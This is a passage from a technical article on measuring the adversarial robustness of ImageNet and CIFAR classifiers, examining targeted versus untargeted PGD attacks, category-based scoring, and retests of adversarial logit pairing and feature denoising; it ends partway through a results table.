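The same classifier could thus appear almost perfectly robust or almost defenseless, and its targeted success rate would be 0.5% either way.

Trying more random targets raises the chance of finding a reachable class only slowly. With nine targets per image, the chance of including at least one of the five reachable classes is about 4%. With 100, the number that Carlini and Wagner sampled, it is about 41%. AutoAttack, the standard test in *RobustBench*, also uses nine targets but doesn't draw them at random. Its targeted attacks, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020),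 aim at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. If the reachable classes are the ones that already score well, as similar dog breeds usually would, nine targets may be enough.

The number five is invented, but some evidence suggests that robust networks have few wrong classes that are easy to reach. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 19 networks trained to resist attack and found that untargeted attacks led to only a limited number of classes. The other classes may still be reachable, because untargeted attacks aren't designed to search for them.

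Whether an attack is targeted or untargeted hardly matters on an undefended network, because nearly every class is reachable at the usual budgets and a good attack of either kind brings accuracy close to zero. The choice matters most for a defense that partly works. If a defense cut the number of reachable classes from 999 to 5, it would help considerably against an attacker who needs one particular label, but it wouldn't raise robust accuracy.

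### Why a missed target can still cause an error

The quantity $q_i$ is less than 1 in practice because an attack aimed at one class also pushes the image away from its own. A classifier computes a raw score $z_j$, called a logit, for each class $j$ and converts the logits into probabilities $p_j$. An attack on target $t$ reduces the loss $-\log p_t$, whose gradient with respect to the logits is

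$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_t - 1 & \text{if } j = t\\ p_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Reducing this loss therefore means raising the target's logit and lowering every other logit in proportion to its current probability. At the start, the correct class usually has most of the probability, so it gets most of the downward push.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a husky as "teapot". The attacker can change only pixels, and any change to them moves all 1,000 logits. As the husky logit falls, the logit for another sled-dog breed that was a close second may overtake it long before the teapot logit does. The attack then starts pushing that breed down too, but it may run out of steps or budget before "teapot" ranks first, leaving the image with a wrong label that isn't the target.

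An attack aimed at a class unlike the true label can still affect the model's prediction when it misses its target. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) compared attacks aimed at classes similar to the true label with attacks aimed at dissimilar ones. It measured how far the final prediction lay from the true label in the model's own ranking of classes, which can be done whether or not the attack hits its target. Dissimilar targets could move predictions further than similar ones by about a third of the whole ranking.

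### Which classes attacked images land in

The strongest argument for random targets is that many of ImageNet's labels barely differ. They include dog breeds and near-synonyms such as "screen" and "television". If most successful untargeted attacks only swap such labels, a classifier could have 0% accuracy under untargeted attack and still recognize every dog as a dog.

Several studies show that such swaps are common. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) sorted the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 categories, including dogs, birds, vehicles and devices. They attacked 3,000 validation images, three per class, on undefended networks. An untargeted iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but 59.5% of the wrong labels were in the same category as the correct label. If the wrong labels had been chosen at random, about 10% would have been in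 the same category, given the category sizes.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, found much the same for transfer attacks. They used 19,025 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They aimed each attack at a chosen class on one network and recorded the label from another network that the altered image also fooled. Of 289,244 such images, 71% landed in one of the top five classes for the original photograph. Many also stayed within their branch of the ImageNet hierarchy, far more often than random wrong labels would have:

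| Group | Classes in the group | Stayed in the group | Expected from random wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that many successful untargeted attacks merely cause plausible misclassifications. But they tested undefended networks and used a PGD budget of 38/255, more than twice the largest in the defense papers.

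The evidence for defended networks comes from smaller images. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) ran a 20-step untargeted PGD attack at 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network still put 75.6% of the misclassified images in the right coarse class (animal or vehicle). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 coarse groups, the figure was 39.1%, compared with about 5% by chance. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats mostly cause them to be classified as dogs.

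But classifiers make the same kind of error without an attack. When Ma and colleagues tested the same two networks on unaltered images, 83.8% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 35.6% of those on CIFAR-100 stayed in the right coarse class, close to the shares under attack. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) reports that, on part of ImageNet, a network that sorts images into 10 broad groups was 96.5% accurate, while one that sorts them into 253 finer classes was 71.2% accurate.

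Any confusion between terrier breeds counts as an error when measuring an ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy. If such confusions are excused only under attack, the clean and attacked accuracies are measured by different standards. Telling breeds apart is also a large part of what ImageNet tests.

Choosing targets at random doesn't consistently exclude trivial errors from the score. Kannan and colleagues reported accuracy, so if the attack made the model classify a husky as a malamute, that counted against the defense whatever the target was. Random targeting only makes the attack search less for trivial errors, and also for serious errors in the 998 wrong classes that weren't chosen as the target.

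### Scoring by category instead

A tester who thinks breed confusions don't matter can stop counting them. Ma and colleagues proposed this in 2021, counting an attack as successful only if the new label belongs to a different coarse class. In a driving system, for example, mistaking a pedestrian for a car would count, but mistaking a car for a bus would not.

Scoring a defense by changes of category also requires a different attack, because an ordinary untargeted attack may stop at a similar class. If Shamsabadi and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 by category under their untargeted attack alone, the network would have seemed to resist on 59.5% of images. When they aimed the iterative attack at the least likely class, 96.9% of the images changed category. The low rate of category changes under the untargeted attack was therefore due to the attack, and the network was vulnerable to serious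 errors on nearly every image.

Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by running a targeted PGD attack toward each fine class outside the image's coarse class in turn, until one succeeds or no classes are left. This is practical on CIFAR. On ImageNet, where 130 of the 1,000 labels are in the dog category, a single photograph of a dog could require 870 runs.

Shamsabadi and colleagues do it in one run by building the categories into the loss. If $s$ is the category of the original label, their attack minimizes

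$$\sum_{j \in s}\max(z_j, 0)\;-\;\max_{j \notin s} z_j$$

The first term pushes down all the positive logits in the category together, so the attack gains nothing by replacing one dog breed with another. The second raises whichever outside class is currently strongest, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a target in advance. Against ResNet-50, this changed the predicted category of at least 99.9% of images with each of the four filters tested. The method imitates filters such as detail enhancement and has no fixed L-infinity budget, so this result isn't directly comparable with the PGD figures, but a PGD attack could use the same loss.

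Another option is to merge the classes before training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced Restricted ImageNet, which keeps only some of the labels and combines them into broad classes such as "Bird" and "Insect". Its "Dog" class covers 118 of the original labels. The stated reason for merging was that adversarial training on the full dataset is difficult and takes a lot of computation, not that some errors are trivial. But merging also prevents an untargeted attack from succeeding by making the model mistake one dog breed for another.

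The rule for merging the scores also matters. To test ordinary 1,000-class networks on Restricted ImageNet, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) averaged the logits within each broad class. An alternative is to take the highest-scoring label and look up its broad class. The two rules can give different answers. If one dog breed has a very high logit and the other 117 have low ones, the average for dogs may be lower than the average for a smaller class with uniformly moderate logits.

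Category scoring has not become the standard for robust ImageNet classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected its models from a leaderboard that ranks them by top-1 accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Top-1 accuracy counts any wrong label as an error, even if the model only mistakes one breed of dog for another.

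## Adversarial logit pairing and its ten-step attack

Kannan and colleagues reported that an Inception v3 network trained with adversarial logit pairing was 27.9% accurate on ImageNet under white-box attack at 16/255. The best earlier result they cited was 1.5%, for a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained in 2016. The attacks were targeted, following the advice of Athalye and colleagues, and took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Four months later, Engstrom and colleagues ran a much longer attack on a network that Kannan and colleagues had released, and the network's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

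### The pairing loss

In adversarial training, the network sees an altered photograph of a cat together with the label "cat". Kannan and colleagues argued that this leaves something out, because nothing in the loss connects the altered photograph with the particular one it came from. Logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference between the logits (the raw class scores) of the two versions. The full loss, as Summers and Dinneen give it in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), is in essence

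$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\alpha L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{c}\big(z_c(x_i)-z_c(x'_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $x'_i$ is the version of image $x_i$ that PGD produces against the current network, and $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, clean and altered images count equally. The pairing term has weight $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of clean and altered images.

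Suppose there are only three classes, and a photograph of a husky gets these logits:

| | Husky | Malamute | Teapot | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 12 | 9 | 1 | Husky |
| Altered image | 8 | 10 | 5 | Malamute |

The differences are 4, −1 and −4, so the pairing term (before weighting by $\lambda$) is (16 + 1 + 16)/2 = 16.5. Training can reduce this term by making the network score the altered image more like the clean one, as Kannan and colleagues intended, but also by shrinking all the logits. If every number in the table is halved, the pairing term drops to about 4.1, and the network still classifies the altered husky as a malamute.

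Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to randomly chosen pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Both add random noise to the training images. Unlike multi-step adversarial training, they barely increase training time. On MNIST, logit squeezing scored 86.4% under PGD, versus 93.2% for adversarial training.

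"Adversarial Logit Pairing" recommended the full method for ImageNet. The method lowered clean accuracy to 72%, which the paper considered a small loss. A ResNet-101 trained with it scored 30.2% under PGD, compared with 1.6% for label smoothing and 0.1% for mixup, two other training methods that discourage overconfident predictions. The paper acknowledged that it had no proof that the true robustness was close to the measured robustness, and that others might develop attacks against the defense.

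### How far ten steps can go

Because Kannan and colleagues published their attack settings, anyone can work out how much of the budget the attack was able to use. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget. In units of 1/255, let $s$ be the starting offset of one pixel value from the original, drawn uniformly between −16 and 16. Suppose that the most harmful change is to raise this value all the way to +16. The distance to go is $16 - s$, which can be as much as 32, but ten steps of 2 cover only 20. The share of pixel values that cannot get there is

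$$P(16 - s > 20) = P(s < -4) = \frac{12}{32} = 37.5\%$$

The same holds for the lower edge. The calculation ignores that values close to black or white have less room to move. With steps of 1/255 instead of 2/255, the share would be 22/32, or about 69%.

Even the 37.5% assumes that all ten steps go the same way. A step in the wrong direction moves the value back by 2 and uses up a step that could have moved it forward by 2, so it costs 4 units:

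| Steps in the wrong direction | Largest net move | Values that cannot reach the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 20/255 | 37.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 16/255 | 50% |
| 2 of 10 | 12/255 | 62.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 8/255 | 75% |

An attack can succeed without pushing every value to the edge, though. If no step goes the wrong way, the values that fall short still end up between 4 and 16 units in the right direction, 10 on average. The average over all values is then 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 16 = 13.75, about 86% of the budget, which is enough against an ordinary network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 16/255 reduced an undefended network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset, from 53.0% to 3.9%.

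The limited reach therefore can't explain the 27.9% by itself. But it leaves the attack very few steps to spare, so if the gradient changes direction a few times, most pixel values end up well short of where they would do the most harm. Sixteen steps would have crossed the whole interval from any starting point. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Kannan and colleagues used a budget of 12/255 and ten steps of 3/255. Those steps cover 30 units when at most 24 are needed, so the SVHN test didn't have this shortfall.

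### Running the attack for longer

Kannan and colleagues released code and trained networks in July 2018. Engstrom and colleagues first used the released evaluation code and changed only the number of steps, from the default of 20 to 100. Accuracy dropped considerably, although they don't give the figure. They then wrote their own standard version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, again at 16/255:

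| Attack on the released network | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random target | 98.6% | 0.6% |
| Untargeted | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The random-target result stays within the threat model of the original claim. The attacker still knows the weights, has the same perturbation budget and must make the network predict a chosen class. Kannan and colleagues did not limit the number of attack steps in their claim. A longer attack removed practically all of the released network's robustness. Engstrom and colleagues reported the untargeted result only for completeness, because Kannan and colleagues had never claimed that the defense resisted untargeted attacks.

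The two rows also show that the attacker's goal mattered little once the attack was long enough, since switching from random targets to untargeted attacks changed accuracy by half a percentage point. A long attack could make this network predict nearly every randomly chosen class, and the short attack had failed because it used too few steps.

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same attacks on an undefended network and found that it also had roughly 0% accuracy at 16/255. For one image, they plotted the loss at each step for both networks and marked where the attack succeeded. The attack needed more steps on the network with logit pairing, whether or not it had a target, and they write that this was generally true of the other images.

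Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps, partly to show how much a defense slows an attack. By their definition, a defense whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps is more resistant to that attack than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. That difference might matter to an attacker who has to alter millions of images with limited computing power. But an attacker with the weights can run a hundred extra steps on one image with very little computation, and the 27.9% was not a claim about how much computation an attack needs.

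### Why the short attack failed

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to find out why the attack needed so many steps. The released network takes 64-by-64-pixel images with 12,288 values each, so a plot can show only a two-dimensional slice of the possible changes. One axis followed the sign of the gradient, and the other followed a random pattern that raises or lowers each value by the same amount. Logit pairing sometimes produced a "bumpier" surface than the undefended network did, with a lower loss close to the original image.

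PGD chooses each step using only the gradient at the current image. If the loss surface is smooth, the gradient's signs change little between steps, and ten small steps add up to one large one. If the surface is bumpy, the signs keep changing and the steps partly cancel. Each reversed step takes 4 units off the 20 that a pixel value could otherwise move. A ten-step run can then end on an image that the network still labels correctly, even though there is an image within the budget that it would mislabel. In this form of gradient masking, the computed gradient is accurate but describes the loss only very close to the current image.

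More steps help because PGD with a fixed step size keeps moving when it reaches a small bump in the loss surface and can eventually drift past it. Larger steps can jump over bumps, and restarts give the attack new starting points.

Mosbach and colleagues measured how much PGD's starting point matters on MNIST. They took a network trained with clean logit pairing, ran PGD on the same image from 10,000 random starts, and compared the final loss of each run with a threshold of $-\ln(0.1)$, or about 2.3. A loss above the threshold means the network gives the correct digit a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine digits must have a higher probability and the image is misclassified. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts produced a loss above the threshold.

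If an attack succeeds on an image in only one run in 1,000, a tester who runs it once will almost certainly count the image as robust, even though 10,000 runs would almost certainly include a success.

A bumpy loss surface is a reason to try stronger attacks, however, and doesn't prove that a network's robustness is false, as a successful attack would. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss of an MNIST network trained on clean images with adversarial logit pairing. The loss had a local maximum at the original image, which should hinder PGD, yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy under their strongest attack.

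Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points instead of computing it directly, but this attack overestimated robustness too. On an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, accuracy was 54.1% after one run of SPSA, 39.0% after one run of well-tuned PGD, and 5.0% after PGD with 10,000 restarts. Like PGD, SPSA climbs the loss surface from its starting point, so it can get stuck at the same local maxima.

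### The released network was not the published one

The 0.6% and the 27.9% come from different networks. In private correspondence with Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result but explained that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released and were still investigating when the retest came out. The retest therefore refutes the claim for the released network and casts strong doubt on the 27.9% without measuring it again.

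The published figure is for an Inception v3, which normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while the released network is a ResNet-50 for images of 64 by 64 pixels. In their benchmark, Dong and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 49.0% for a ResNet-50 with logit pairing, far below the 72% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for their network.

The training also differed, which is probably the most important qualification. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended training on both clean and altered images, plus the pairing term. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the network that Engstrom's group tested was trained to classify only clean images, so altered images entered its loss only through the pairing term. This is equivalent to setting $\alpha = 1$ in the loss above, which leaves no term that directly penalizes a wrong label on an altered image. Engstrom and colleagues raised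 a related objection to the method itself. The min-max approach of Mądry and colleagues trains only on images altered by the attacker, whereas logit pairing also minimizes the loss on clean images, so its objective is different.

Despite these doubts, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) still used the 27.9% as a baseline in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, where they compared their own defense with it under a ten-step attack.

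### Steps, step size and restarts on Tiny ImageNet

Mosbach and colleagues went further and tested many versions of the defense, including the recommended one. Their closest substitute for ImageNet was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 100,000 training images and 10,000 validation images of 64 by 64 pixels. They tested another network that Kannan and colleagues had released, which was trained on the full ImageNet and then adapted to Tiny ImageNet. They also trained a series of ResNet-50 networks from scratch, using ten-step attacks in the adversarial training.

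All results in the next table are for random-target attacks at 16/255 on 1,000 images. "Half altered" and "all altered" refer to the share of training images that were adversarial. During training, targeted attacks used the least likely class as the target.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps of 2/255 | 400 steps of 4/255 | The same, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
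| Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Released network with logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half altered, targeted | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half altered, targeted, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All altered, targeted | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| All altered, targeted, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| Half altered, untargeted | 54.7% | 23.1% | 21.5% | 17.9% |
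| Half altered, untargeted, with pairing | 37.4% | 26.1% | 23.2% | 20.1% |

The released network had the highest accuracy in the ten-step column but lost nearly all of it under stronger attacks. More and larger steps lowered its accuracy by 21.8 points, and restarts lowered it by another 6.4. The number of steps and the step size changed together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. The strongest attack computed up to 40,000 gradients per image, compared with ten for the ten-step attack.

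A short attack also made different defenses look similarly robust. The six networks in the table trained on altered images scored between 23.1% and 26.3% under ten steps, but between 9.4% and 20.1% under the strongest attack. The network with the lowest ten-step score, trained on half untargeted examples without pairing, had the second-highest score in the last column. Dong and colleagues also found in their benchmark that the number of attack steps could change which of two defenses looked more robust, so a comparison at a single setting is not enough to rank them.

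The network trained on half targeted examples with pairing is the closest in the table to what Kannan and colleagues recommended for ImageNet. Its ten-step accuracy of 26.3% is close to their 27.9%, and the strongest attack cut it to 13.5%. If the unreleased Inception v3 behaved the same way, it would have kept about half of its reported accuracy under a stronger random-target attack. This is only a rough guide, since the two networks differ in architecture, image size and number of classes, but it suggests that the 0.6% result may understate the full method's robustness.

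Under the strongest attack, adding the pairing term to targeted training raised accuracy by 4.1 points when half the training images were altered and by 0.2 points when all of them were. The 0.2-point gain amounts to two images out of 1,000, and it came with a 4.2-point drop in clean accuracy. When Mosbach and colleagues instead aimed the strongest attack at the least likely class, pairing lowered the accuracy of the network trained only on altered images from 21.8% to 19.7%. With untargeted training on half altered images, pairing added 2.2 points under random-target attack but lowered clean accuracy by 17.3 points.

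The choice of attack used in training often mattered more than pairing did. Engstrom and colleagues had criticized the decision to train on targeted examples, and Mosbach and colleagues tested this by training on untargeted ones instead. With half the training images altered and no pairing, this change raised accuracy under the strongest random-target attack from 9.4% to 17.9%, and clean accuracy rose too. Under the ten-step attack, however, targeted training had scored higher, at 25.1% against 23.1%. When all the training images were altered, untargeted training reached only 12.5% under the strongest attack, against 16.3% for targeted training. Its clean accuracy was just 19.6%, which suggests that the training itself had largely failed.

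The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too high. The group's evaluation code, *evaluating logit pairing methods* (hosted under the account uds-lsv), draws each random target from all 200 classes, including the correct one. For about one image in 200, the attack therefore pushes the network toward the right answer. The code keeps the same target for an image through all its restarts, so even 100 restarts can't correct this. This probably explains why the undefended network kept 0.4% accuracy under the strongest random-target attack but 0.0% when the target was the least likely class. The effect is too small to change the comparisons above.

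### Gains on smaller images

Mosbach and colleagues used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their default attack used a single start, with 40 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 40 steps of 2.55/255 can move a pixel at most 102/255, but with a budget of 76.5/255 the far edge of the allowed range can be 153/255 away, so the attack may be unable to reach it from a third of starting points. Their strongest attack used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on CIFAR-10.

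| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, clean images | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half altered | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half altered, with pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
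| All altered | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| All altered, with pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The two low-compute methods offered practically no robustness. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had the best score under the default attack but one of the worst under the strongest attack.

Adversarial logit pairing did better, adding 1.7 points of accuracy on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack when half the training images were altered. Even the version trained to classify only clean images, which failed on ImageNet, did slightly better than adversarial training on both datasets. But when all the training images were altered, pairing lowered MNIST accuracy by 2.3 points under the strongest attack, though it raised accuracy by 1.4 points under the default attack.

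The CIFAR-10 gains also look less impressive compared with a trivial classifier. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that answers "cat" to every picture is right 10% of the time under any attack. The best network in the table scored 10.7%. The budget of 16/255 was probably too large for this comparison, since papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use 8/255.

Mosbach and colleagues concluded that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness beyond adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. They left open whether the remaining gain is real or comes from a loss surface on which their strongest attack still fails.

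### The effect of smaller logits

Summers and Dinneen studied why pairing raises accuracy under attack at all, and their explanation is the shrinking of the logits seen in the husky example. If a common factor $\gamma$ multiplies all the logits, the pairing term for one class is $\frac{1}{2}(\gamma z_c - \gamma z'_c)^2$, where $z_c$ and $z'_c$ are the logits of the clean and altered image. Its derivative is

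$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \gamma}\,\frac{1}{2}\big(\gamma z_c - \gamma z'_c\big)^2 = \gamma\,(z_c - z'_c)^2$$

For positive $\gamma$, this derivative is positive whenever the two logits differ. Training moves against the derivative, so the pairing term pushes the scale of the logits toward zero. The rest of the loss counteracts this, because a network with tiny logits can't give the correct class a high probability.

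They checked this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. Pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. They then replaced the pairing term with a direct penalty on large logits, keeping ordinary adversarial training. Under a ten-step PGD attack, this recovered slightly more than half of the improvement from pairing. Adding the penalty to a network that already used pairing made the results worse, which fits the idea that pairing was already shrinking the logits.

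Dividing all the logits of a trained network by the same positive number doesn't change which class ranks first, so it can't change the network's labels or its robust accuracy. Smaller logits can therefore make a network more robust only if the pressure to keep them small changes what the network learns in training. Summers and Dinneen measured their "slightly more than half" of the gain with a ten-step attack. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, logit squeezing passed this kind of test before its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. That network had no adversarial training, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason to doubt that this half of the gain was all real.

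Label smoothing raises the same doubt. It lowers the correct class's target from 100% and spreads the difference over the other classes, which also keeps logits small. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, without any altered images, and it scored over 40% under ten-step PGD. The range of its logits shrank from about 20 to about 1.2. Moving just 1% of the target to the wrong classes raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually. Summers and Dinneen found this hard to explain, but gradient masking would produce a large jump under a one-step attack and a small one under a multi-step attack.

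They accepted that adversarial logit pairing had failed on ImageNet under long white-box attacks, but pointed out that nobody had refuted its gains on smaller datasets. The improvement held up in their own CIFAR-10 tests under attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

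## Feature denoising tested with random targets, then without

Xie and colleagues used the 27.9% from logit pairing as their baseline and reported 55.7% accuracy for their own defense under a ten-step random-target attack at 16/255. The network kept 42.6% accuracy when they extended the attack to 2,000 steps, whereas the released logit-pairing network had collapsed under a shorter attack of the same kind. But when Qin and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on the denoising network with the same perturbation budget, its accuracy fell to 7.5%.

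### Denoising blocks and 30-step training

Each layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly the layer responds to some pattern at each position in the image. Xie and colleagues compared the feature maps of clean photographs with those of altered copies. The strong responses to a clean photograph were mostly on the object, but in the altered copy they also appeared all over the background, although the pixels had barely changed. They called these extra responses noise and set out to filter them inside the network. Their evidence for the noise was visual, and they found the noise hard to measure, partly because adding a filter changes the scale of all the features.

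Their denoising block first replaces the features at each position $i$ with a weighted average over all positions $j$:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of features at position $j$, $f$ sets the weight of each position, and $C(x)$ is a normalizing factor. In the best version, the weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the two positions match, as in the self-attention of a language model. The block then passes the average through a small trainable layer (a 1×1 convolution) and adds the result to its own input, so that training can adjust how much filtering to apply. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under a 100-step attack dropped from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without adding the input back, the network didn't train.

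The researchers put four denoising blocks into a ResNet-152, one after each of its four main groups of layers. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through these blocks. Attackers could not do this with some earlier defenses that cleaned the pixels, but they got around those defenses by approximating the gradient.

The rest of the defense is adversarial training. For every batch, Xie and colleagues ran 30 steps of PGD with random targets, a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 1/255. They started from a random point for 80% of the batches and from the original images for the others. They trained only on the altered images. This takes roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. A ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks took about 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs.

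### Accuracy under random-target attacks

Xie and colleagues tested on all 50,000 validation images and counted any wrong label as an error, whether or not it was the target:

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, plain | – | 49.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-152, plain | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

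The evaluation of feature denoising was much better than the one for logit pairing. The longest attack had 200 times as many steps, the test set was complete, and the group stated the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. The group also released its trained networks, so later testers could attack the same networks used for the published figures, which Engstrom and colleagues hadn't been able to do for logit pairing.

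The 55.7% is still too high, even for a random-target attacker, and the group's own longer attacks show it. The ten-step attack used steps of 1.6/255, which add up to 16/255. As in the test of logit pairing, the random start leaves some pixel values too far from the most harmful edge to reach it, in this case half of them. The longer attacks used steps of 1/255, for which the same calculation gives:

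| Steps | Values that cannot reach the far edge | Accuracy with denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 55.7% |
| 20 | 37.5% | 53.3% |
| 30 | 6.3% | 49.9% |
| 40 | 0% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 45.5% |

In this range, the largest drop in accuracy per ten steps comes between 20 and 30, when most of the remaining values also come within reach of the edge. The plain ResNet-152 shows the same pattern. After 40 steps, distance no longer limits the attack, but accuracy fell another 6 points by step 2,000, presumably because the attack needed more steps to find effective changes. By then the attack had nearly stopped improving, and the plain network scored slightly higher at 2,000 steps (39.2%) than at the previous point on the group's graph (38.9%). Restarts might have lowered these figures further, as they did when Mosbach and colleagues attacked networks trained with logit pairing, but Xie and colleagues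 don't report any.

The plain ResNet-152, which had no denoising, already scored 52.5%, accounting for 24.6 of the 27.8 points of improvement over the 27.9%. The group acknowledged that it was comparing whole systems, with different networks and code, and that the robustness of logit pairing was in dispute.

The paper's abstract gives the number of attack steps next to the 55.7% but leaves out the random targets and the budget. Facebook AI (2019) left out all three when it announced the work, comparing 55.7% with 27.9% "under white-box attacks". A reader of the announcement could easily have concluded that an attacker with full knowledge of the network would fail on more than half of all images.

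### What the blocks added

The denoising blocks raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points at 10 attack steps, 3.8 at 100 and 3.4 at 2,000. With 50,000 test images, differences of this size are unlikely to come from the choice of images. To check whether the extra layers alone could explain the gain, Xie and colleagues added four ordinary residual blocks in one experiment and four denoising blocks without the filter in another. Every version with a filter did better than both, even the one that simply averaged neighboring positions.

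However, the blocks also raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points, from 62.3% to 65.3%, so the denoising network was nearly as far ahead before any attack. At 2,000 attack steps, it kept 65% of its clean accuracy and the plain network kept 63%, so the blocks made little difference to the share of clean accuracy the attack removed.

The denoising blocks made no clear difference in networks trained only on clean images. The plain ResNet-152 scored 78.91% and the version with the blocks scored 79.08%, a difference the researchers considered insignificant. The blocks therefore seem to help a network cope with adversarial training, and the benefit appears on both clean and altered images.

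### The same networks without a target

Qin and colleagues tested both published ResNet-152 networks in 2019, as baselines for a defense of their own. Their defense trains a network to keep its loss close to linear around each training image, so that an attack in training needs fewer steps. All the results below are at 16/255, on the first 1,000 test images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted | Success rate, random target |
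|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| With denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Their untargeted attack maximizes $z_s - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_s$ is the highest logit of any wrong class. The leading wrong class $s$ can change between steps. The attack took 200 steps and ran from 20 random starting points. It used Adam, an optimizer that scales each step using earlier gradients, instead of the sign of the gradient. The group also reduced the step size twice during each run, which they found especially helpful against gradient masking.

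The drop from 42.6% to 7.5% doesn't measure the effect of the attack's goal alone, because the loss, the optimizer, the numbers of steps and restarts, and the test images also changed. The images can't explain the drop, since the denoising network's clean accuracy was slightly higher on the first 1,000 than on all 50,000 (66.8% against 65.3%). The change of loss and optimizer could more plausibly explain it.

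A separate experiment largely rules it out. Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, report results for the plain ResNet-152 under PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, on all 50,000 images at 16/255. Between the targeted and untargeted tests, they changed only the goal. They also tested a ResNet-152 that they had trained in a different way:

| Network | Clean | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 100 steps | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 100 steps |
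|---|---|---|---|---|---|
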